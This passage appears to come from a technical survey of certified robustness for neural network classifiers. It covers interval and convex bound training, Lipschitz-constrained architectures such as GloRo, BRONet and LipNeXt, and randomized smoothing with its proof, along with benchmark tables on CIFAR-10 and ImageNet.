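L_worst = max L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Computing this exactly is as hard as complete verification. An attack gives a lower estimate, L_attack = L(x_adv, y), where x_adv is the worst input the attack found. Adversarial training uses this estimate. For an upper bound, let m_i be the lowest value that intervals allow for f_y − f_i anywhere in the ball. Then

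L_interval = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)),

and L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_interval. If L_interval is below ln 2, about 0.693, every m_i must be positive, so the input is certified.

For the two-neuron network with a = 1, the worst-case loss is 0.474. An attack that reaches (1, 0) gives this loss, while one that stops at (0.5, 0) gives a loss of 0.201. The interval loss is 1.701.

### Convex bounds and growing intervals

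Wong and Kolter proposed in 2018 to train on an upper bound from a convex relaxation. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies in [l, u], their method uses two parallel lines with slope s = u/(u − l):

s·z ≤ h ≤ s·(z − l).

This is the zonotope described earlier, whose bound of 3 for the two-neuron network gives a loss of 0.974. The bound comes from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so gradient descent can lower this loss like any other.

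Gowal and colleagues, also in 2018, used plain intervals instead. They started at radius 0, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss, and raised the radius to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. In the two-neuron network, intervals at radius r show that the margin is at least 2.5 − 2r(1 + a). The pressure on a is proportional to r, so it starts at zero and grows gradually. Their loss also moved from ordinary to interval loss along the way:

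κ·L(x, y) + (1 − κ)·L_interval, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

Shi and colleagues later shortened the training schedule by choosing starting weights that keep interval widths steady from layer to layer and by adding a penalty to control which neurons are active.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and found that, contrary to what one would expect, training on tighter bounds gave lower certified accuracy. They measured tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The table gives their results for small convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at L-infinity radius 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

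| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the final bound | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
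| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so its best possible weights certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for intervals. Gradient descent doesn't find these weights, and Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

The first is continuity. For example, if a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], its true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. When w ≤ 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with the constant line 0 and gets the correct minimum. When w is just above 0, it switches to the line x + w, and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on one side of such a jump doesn't reflect the value on the other side, so a training step that crosses it can make the bound much worse.

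Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope u/(u − l) is a fraction, and each further layer combines many such fractions. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, their degree can reach 60,000. Interval bounds are piecewise linear, which makes them much easier to optimise.

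Most of this evidence is a correlation across five methods, but Jovanović and colleagues also varied the number of jumps directly. They artificially loosened interval bounds and added different numbers of jumps, while keeping tightness roughly the same. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with about a thousand times as many. A continuous but looser version reached 80.0%, so tightness helps when there are few jumps. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property usually harmed another, and no repaired version beat plain intervals.

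### Small boxes and mixed losses

If interval bounds are the easiest to train on but too loose over the whole ball, one remedy is to compute them over only part of it. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs an attack and then places a small box around the resulting point. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and its centre is shifted inwards if necessary to keep the whole box inside the ball. The training loss is the interval loss on that box alone.

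In the two-neuron network with λ = 0.2, if the attack finds (1, 0), the loss is computed over a box of radius 0.2 around (0.8, 0). Interval bounds limit h₁ + h₂ to 2.4 in this box, which gives a loss of 0.644. This is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.474 than the 1.701 that intervals give over the full box. Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives interval training.

The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the worst case, because the small box may not contain the worst input. If the attack had stopped at (0.5, 0), the box around that point would have given a limit of 1.8, below the true maximum of 2. The certificate is still sound, because a separate verifier produces it after training.

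MTL-IBP, published in 2024, mixes the two estimates directly:

(1 − t)·L_attack + t·L_interval, with t between 0 and 1.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) places both methods in a family of "expressive" losses, which can be adjusted continuously from the attack estimate to the interval bound. The best setting depends on the radius, with much less weight on the interval loss at small radii.

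These methods need a strong verifier when the radius is small. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. Certified training also makes branch and bound easier by leaving fewer unstable neurons to split. On MNIST at radius 0.1, *CTBENCH* found about a third as many unstable neurons after interval training as after a leading form of adversarial training.

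### Comparisons under equal tuning

New methods usually looked better than old ones partly because their inventors had tuned them more thoroughly. *CTBENCH* reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned each systematically. It also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers. All methods used the same seven-layer convolutional network, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

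Interval training gained most at 2/255, where its certified accuracy rose from a published 52.9% to 56.0%, still below MTL-IBP's 64.4%. At 8/255, the gap in certified accuracy shrank to 0.13 points, and MTL-IBP's main advantage was its higher ordinary accuracy, 54.3% against 48.5% for interval training.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that reporting a single result per method hides the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials per method and setting, kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures, and verified a selection of them with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Older methods improved considerably. CROWN-IBP starts training with CROWN's final bound and moves towards interval bounds. At radius 2/255, its certified accuracy rose from 57.1% in *CTBENCH*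 to 60.9%, and its ordinary accuracy rose by almost nine points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, plain interval training reached 94.0% certified accuracy, matching the best result from any newer method.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network, the student, to match the teacher's last hidden layer as well as to lower an expressive loss. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack half of the MTL-IBP loss:

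(1 − t)·KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + t·L_interval.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes for larger margins. Matching the teacher gives the student a finite target, which may make the loss smoother. The interval weight t was 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at radius 8/255.

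The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 photographs. For each correctly classified image, the researchers first ran AutoAttack and then tried to verify robustness with intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN and full α,β-CROWN, with a total limit of 1,000 seconds.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ordinary and then certified accuracy, and each radius has its own trained network.

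| Method | Tested by | Verifier and limit | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | *CTBENCH* | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SABR | *CTBENCH* | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH* | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
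| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | OVAL, 600 s | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in both columns, but its lead is about half a point, roughly the same as the largest standard deviation Kaulen and colleagues found when they retrained networks with three different seeds. The AD-CERT paper reports a lead of 5.4 points at 2/255 over its own rerun of CC-Dist. Most of that apparent advantage comes from a weak rerun, which certified only 59.8%, whereas De Palma's six runs averaged 64.4%. The evidence for AD-CERT's lead is somewhat stronger at 8/255, where it averaged 35.8% over three seeds with little variation, against 35.1%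 for MTL-IBP.

Published figures are probably too high in general, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, tuning on a held-out part of the training data instead. The networks chosen that way did worse on the test set in nearly every comparison.

The smaller competition network described earlier still has the best certified accuracy at 2/255, 66.0%, and its ordinary accuracy is higher than that of any network in the table. At 8/255, AD-CERT's 35.8% is the best for a ReLU network, but SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.4% with 54.8% ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, retuned MTL-IBP leads with 30.7% certified and 39.8% ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 14.1% certified accuracy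 at 1/255.

### What the network gives up

Certified training most visibly reduces ordinary accuracy. With standard training, the seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* classifies 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With AD-CERT, accuracy is 12 points lower at radius 2/255 and 38 points lower at 8/255. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the drop is only about a quarter of a point, so its size depends heavily on the task and the radius.

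Certified training also switches neurons off. A neuron that is off throughout the ball adds no width to the intervals, so the interval loss rewards turning neurons off, and they are hard to reactivate later. A network with fewer active neurons is not necessarily worse. On MNIST at radius 0.1, *CTBENCH* found that MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than interval training but had higher ordinary and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than interval training did, which seems to help at larger radii. No certified method did this on CIFAR-10.

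The remaining neurons have less freedom in their weights. Through several linear layers, intervals are exact only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. In the two-neuron network, the paths from x₂ have opposite signs, which is why training shrinks a. *CTBENCH* measured how close the interval widths in trained networks were to the best possible widths. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, because training had constrained their weights the least and left more of the proof to the verifier. At large radii, the networks had much tighter intervals, and loosening them did not reliably help.

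Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but their theorem doesn't show how to find the weights of such a network by training.

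## Can a network be built so that a certificate comes with each prediction?

Bound propagation requires a new computation for every input. A certificate that takes less computation uses only the margin, which the network computes anyway, and a limit on how fast the margin can shrink as the input moves. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the network's designers fix this constant in advance, dividing the margin by it gives a certified radius for each prediction.

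### Turning a margin into a radius

Suppose the vector of all class scores has Lipschitz constant L under the L2 norm. Moving the input by a distance r then moves the score vector by at most L·r. The lead of the predicted class y over another class j is f_y − f_j, which is the product of the score vector with a vector containing one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. That second vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2·L·r. The prediction therefore stays the same up to

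radius = margin / (√2·L).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the change lowers the top score and raises its rival's by the same amount. If L is instead the constant of the margin itself, the formula needs no such allowance:

radius = margin / L.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant certified the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

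### Multiplying the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer under L2, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every vector by exactly √2. The last layer computes 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and its norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, so at (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This equals the true distance to the boundary, whose nearest point is (1.25, 0). Dividing by √2 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.884, slightly more than the 0.833 from linear bounds. That advantage depends on having only two inputs, because with d inputs the conversion divides by √d.

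The same method works directly in L-infinity, where a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers then have constant 2, so the certified radius is 2.5/4 = 0.625, the same as with intervals. Leino and colleagues found that products of layer constants are loose in L-infinity for larger networks too, and most work on Lipschitz certificates uses L2.

The L2 product is exact here because the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The layer therefore stretches all directions equally, including the one to which the last layer is most sensitive. In ordinary networks, the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and shrinks x₂ to a tenth, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the bound is 4,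 but together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length, which makes the bound 20 times too large.

In a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, Leino and colleagues found that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was above ten million, while the steepest slopes they could find close to the test images averaged 96. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so the practical remedy is to build networks for which the product is close to the exact constant.

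### Three ways to impose the limit

One option, used in Parseval networks (2017), is to add the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each weight matrix W, where β sets its strength. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. Because it competes with the classification loss, the weights end up only close to orthogonal, and the designers still have to compute each layer's norm after training. The usual method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early can produce false certificates.

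Parameterisation removes the competition. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into weights that always satisfy the limit. Several formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed. The matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is its inverse. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, is orthogonal for a similar reason. When A is a two-by-two matrix with t and −t off the diagonal, the exponential rotates the plane through an angle t, and the Cayley transform rotates it through 2·arctan(t). Training can change t freely and the layer remains a rotation.

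Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use reflections instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. If V is the single column (1 − √2, 1), W is the first layer of the two-neuron network divided by √2. One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but the formula needs no infinite series or repeated approximation. Their network, BRONet, stacks many of these layers.

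AOL and SLL require only that the norm be at most 1. AOL divides each column of θ by a number that grows with the column's overlap with the others, since overlapping columns can together stretch an input a lot. SLL applies a similar scaling inside a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input. Residual layers make deep networks easier to train, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives their general bound as 1 plus the constant of the correction. If each correction had constant 1, the bounds for twenty ordinary residual layers would multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. SLL chooses the correction so that the constant of the whole layer stays at 1.

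Convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image, are harder to make orthogonal, because making each filter orthogonal does not make the whole layer orthogonal. Cayley and BRONet layers use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. This takes considerable time and memory.

The last option changes the optimiser. It starts from an orthogonal W and, at each step, multiplies W by the exponential of a small matrix that changes sign when transposed. That exponential is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would add a matrix to W, and the result would usually not be orthogonal.

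### Activations that keep lengths

ReLU satisfies the limit, but the margin can change much more slowly than the limit allows. At (−1, 0) in the two-neuron network, both neurons are off and the margin is again 2.5, so the certificate is again 1.25. The true distance to the boundary is 2.25, because the margin stays flat until x₁ reaches 0. A certificate is exact only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way from the input to the boundary.

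GroupSort helps with this by sorting the values within small groups of neurons instead of setting negative ones to zero, as ReLU does. Sorting rearranges the values without losing any. The version with groups of two, called MinMax, outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Leino and colleagues obtained substantially higher certified accuracy with MinMax than with ReLU.

Sorting also has a theoretical advantage over ReLU. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, while similarly constrained ReLU networks cannot represent even the absolute value function at its full slope. The approximation result uses L-infinity constraints on the weights, so it does not directly cover the L2 networks discussed here. ReLU's disadvantage also depends on the architecture, since Murari and colleagues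 showed in 2025 that residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1.

### Training for margins

Certificates take little compute when the network's Lipschitz constant L is fixed, but the certified radius depends on the margin between the class scores. One common loss subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy. If the offset is √2·L·ε, where ε is the target radius, the true class still has the highest score only when the image is certifiable at ε.

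GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class for "not certified". Its score is the highest value of

f_j + K_j·ε

over the classes j other than the predicted class y, where K_j is the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_j. This is the most that a rival could gain on y within the ball. If the extra class wins, the system abstains. In the two-neuron network with ε = 1, its score is 2 above the rival's and 0.5 below the predicted class's, so the network answers. With ε = 1.3 it is 2.6 above the rival's, and the network abstains. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the extra class never counted as correct, which penalises weights that make K_j unnecessarily large.

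Leino and colleagues proved that using one Lipschitz constant for all inputs need not reduce what is certifiable, even when a network is steep in some places and flat in others. Suppose that some classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε. Any two of these points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, so a boundary halfway between them stays more than ε from both. A score equal to the distance from that boundary has constant 1 everywhere and certifies every point in the set. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a score.

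GloRo reached 77.0% ordinary and 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255. Running certification on the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. The product of the layer norms, which is an upper bound on the network's slope, was 15.8. A search found slopes as high as 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too large. Using 11.0 instead would have raised certified accuracy to about 64%, though the true maximum slope may be higher than 11.0.

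A later loss, EMMA, applies margins to the scores of all rival classes at once, whereas GloRo's extra class follows only the strongest rival. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced EMMA and combined it with a residual architecture called LiResNet to produce the first deterministic certificates at ImageNet scale.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small constant is not flexible enough to give every training image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss is

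−T·(1 − p)^β·ln p,

where p is the probability of the true class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as an image becomes safe, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284.

### How much the choice of layer matters

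Lai and colleagues also tested seven kinds of layer in one architecture, with the same loss and the same additional training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRONet's layers had the highest accuracy, but layers with a simple penalty reached 78.1%. LOT, another orthogonal layer, had the lowest, and it needed so much memory that the network had room for only two main layers instead of twelve. The more efficient designs therefore seem to help mostly by allowing larger networks.

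Adding four million generated images made a much bigger difference, raising LiResNet's certified accuracy from 69.8% to 78.1%. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains soon require enormous amounts of data.

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, without generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35.3% for LiResNet, 36.6% with the new loss, 37.1% with a change to the architecture also added, and 37.6% with the new layers also added. More than half of the improvement came from the loss. On CIFAR-10, the same loss slightly reduced the larger BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255, from 43.0% to 42.5%.

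### LipNeXt and billion-parameter networks

Until recently, Lipschitz networks gained little from extra size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026) removes two of the main sources of overhead by keeping weights orthogonal through the optimiser and replacing convolutions with shifts.

The small learning rates that suit large models keep each optimiser step small, so a few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough. For the smallest steps, I + A + A²/2 is sufficient. The remaining errors would accumulate, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Without these resets, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. To steady training, the optimiser also periodically returns to its position several steps earlier and applies only half of the total movement since then.

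The shifts follow from a theorem about filters that act on one channel, meaning one layer of values across the image, and wrap around at its edges. Hu and colleagues proved that such a filter preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This filter shifts the image, and also flips the sign of its values if the entry is −1. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels doesn't preserve all distances, because it erases a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s.

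Each LipNeXt block first mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix. It then shifts a quarter of them by one pixel, with equal shares going left, right, up and down, and undoes the mixing. A second orthogonal matrix follows, and then an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The shifts carry information further across the image with each block. Without them, certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%, perhaps because information about position is then lost. Each block also adds a learned signal for position, since the shifts wrap around the edges of the image and would otherwise hide it.

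The table shows CIFAR-10 results at three L2 radii. The smallest, 36/255, covers changing every value at once by about 0.65 brightness steps.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
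| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet at about the same size and without generated images, by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and added generated images to counter it. Even with those images, doubling the parameters from 256 to 512 million added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255.

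An L2 radius of 108/255 covers an L-infinity radius of about 1.95/255 on these images, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% can be compared with the 66.0% that a ReLU network with certified training reached at 2/255. The ReLU network does better against L-infinity changes of this size, but its ordinary accuracy is lower, at 83.5%. LipNeXt's certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, and it requires no verifier.

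On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for two radii, without generated images. With 2 billion parameters, the model for radius 36/255 reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the model for radius 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. With 1 billion parameters, certified accuracy was 40.3% at 36/255 and 21.1% at radius 1. The gain at radius 1 is large, since LiResNet had certified only 14.2% there. At 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt's lead depends on which result it is compared with. At radius 1, LipNeXt is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 using random noise, although their guarantee is probabilistic.

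LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. The 2-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes. LipNeXt can train in a 16-bit number format, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers.

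Hu and colleagues studied how certified accuracy at radius 1 changes with network size, using 400 of ImageNet's classes. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 2,048 and then to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and 30.0%. These gains show no sign of flattening yet, but each doubling of width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

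### Why attention is a problem

Transformers would be an obvious way to scale further, but their central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, with a weighted average of all the items. The weights depend on products between the items, so a change to one item is multiplied by the size of the others.

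Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this sensitivity has no upper limit. In a simple case, the sequence consists of the three numbers 0, s and −s, and the weight of item j in the average for item i is proportional to exp(x_i·x_j). The output for the first item is the plain average, 0. If that item changes slightly, the weights shift towards s or −s, and the output changes at a rate of

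(1 + 2s²)/3.

This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and no single constant holds for every s.

If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists, but in the bounds that Luo and colleagues review, it grows with both the sequence length and the size of the inputs. One of the tighter bounds, by Castin and colleagues, grows with the square root of the sequence length and the square of the input size.

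Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which bases the weights on the distance between items instead of their product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite if the same matrix transforms both items before they are compared. Their bound on this constant in the L2 norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length, so the certified radii for long sequences are small. LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose sensitivity is unbounded when an item's values are nearly equal. Such changes have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

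## How does adding random noise give a certificate?

Randomized smoothing limits how fast a classifier's answer can change without restricting the classifier's layers, so it works with any classifier, including a transformer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small shift of the input barely changes which noisy copies are likely, so the vote shares can change only slightly, however erratic the classifier is.

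Let F be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

G(x) = the class c for which P(F(x + noise) = c) is highest,

where the noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each input value independently. If the winning class has probability p, G returns that class everywhere within an L2 distance of

radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. At p = 0.5 the radius is 0.

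### From differential privacy to an exact radius

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. An algorithm that draws on a database is differentially private if changing one record hardly alters the probabilities of its outputs. Each probability may grow by at most a factor e^ε plus a small constant δ. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer and averages the class scores. An attack within the chosen distance can then divide the top average score by about e^ε and multiply a rival's by the same factor, so the prediction holds if

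top score > e^(2ε)·(rival's score) + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

This bound is valid but loose. Bai Li and colleagues improved it later in 2018, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the class probabilities can support:

radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), this radius is never smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The shorter formula is easier to use, but it certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the vote. The longer one still can, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, it gives a radius of 0.18.

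### The proof

Suppose the attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, where δ is now the attacker's change and r is its L2 length. We know only that F returns class A with probability p on noisy copies of x. Given this, we need the lowest probability with which F could return A on noisy copies of x + δ.

At any point z, let t be the distance that z lies from x in the direction of δ. The density of the noise around x + δ equals the density around x multiplied by

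exp((2rt − r²)/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on t and rises with it, so the points with the lowest ratio are those with t below some cut-off. The worst possible F assigns A to these points. Any other F with the same probability p of A around x swaps some of them for points with a higher ratio, which leaves the probability of A around x unchanged but raises it around x + δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.

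For noise around x, t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cut-off that gives probability p is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For noise around x + δ, the mean of t is r instead, and A's probability in the worst case is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half exactly when r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which proves the shorter formula. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, A still has at least 63% of the vote at distance 1. For the longer formula, the same argument in reverse limits the runner-up's probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), and A stays ahead until its lower limit meets this upper limit.

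The worst-case F is a possible classifier, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so no proof that uses only the class probabilities can certify a larger radius. A particular network may be much more robust than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier for which G gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the same theorem using a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, the function σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under L2. It is positive when A has more than half the vote, so it serves as the margin does in a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The paper also gives a proof based on the Lipschitz constant of p_A(x) itself, but the radius from that proof is never more than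 about 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

### Smoothing the small examples

The linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has its boundary at distance 1 from the input (2, 1). With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of the input stays on the same side of the boundary with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Smoothing leaves the predictions of a two-class linear classifier unchanged.

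In the two-neuron network at (0, 0), noise with σ = 0.5 leaves the answer unchanged with probability 0.9936. The certified radius is 1.245, just below the base network's true distance to the boundary, 1.25. With σ = 1, the probability falls to 0.867 and the radius to 1.11, because more of the noise reaches more distant parts of the boundary.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier G, not the base network F, so anyone who certifies G but then runs F alone has no guarantee. The two can disagree. At (1.2, 0), for example, the two-neuron network has a positive margin of 0.1, but with σ = 1 only about 48% of the noisy copies get the same label, so G returns the other class.

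### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger set of copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate's label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit on the candidate's true probability.
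4. If this limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

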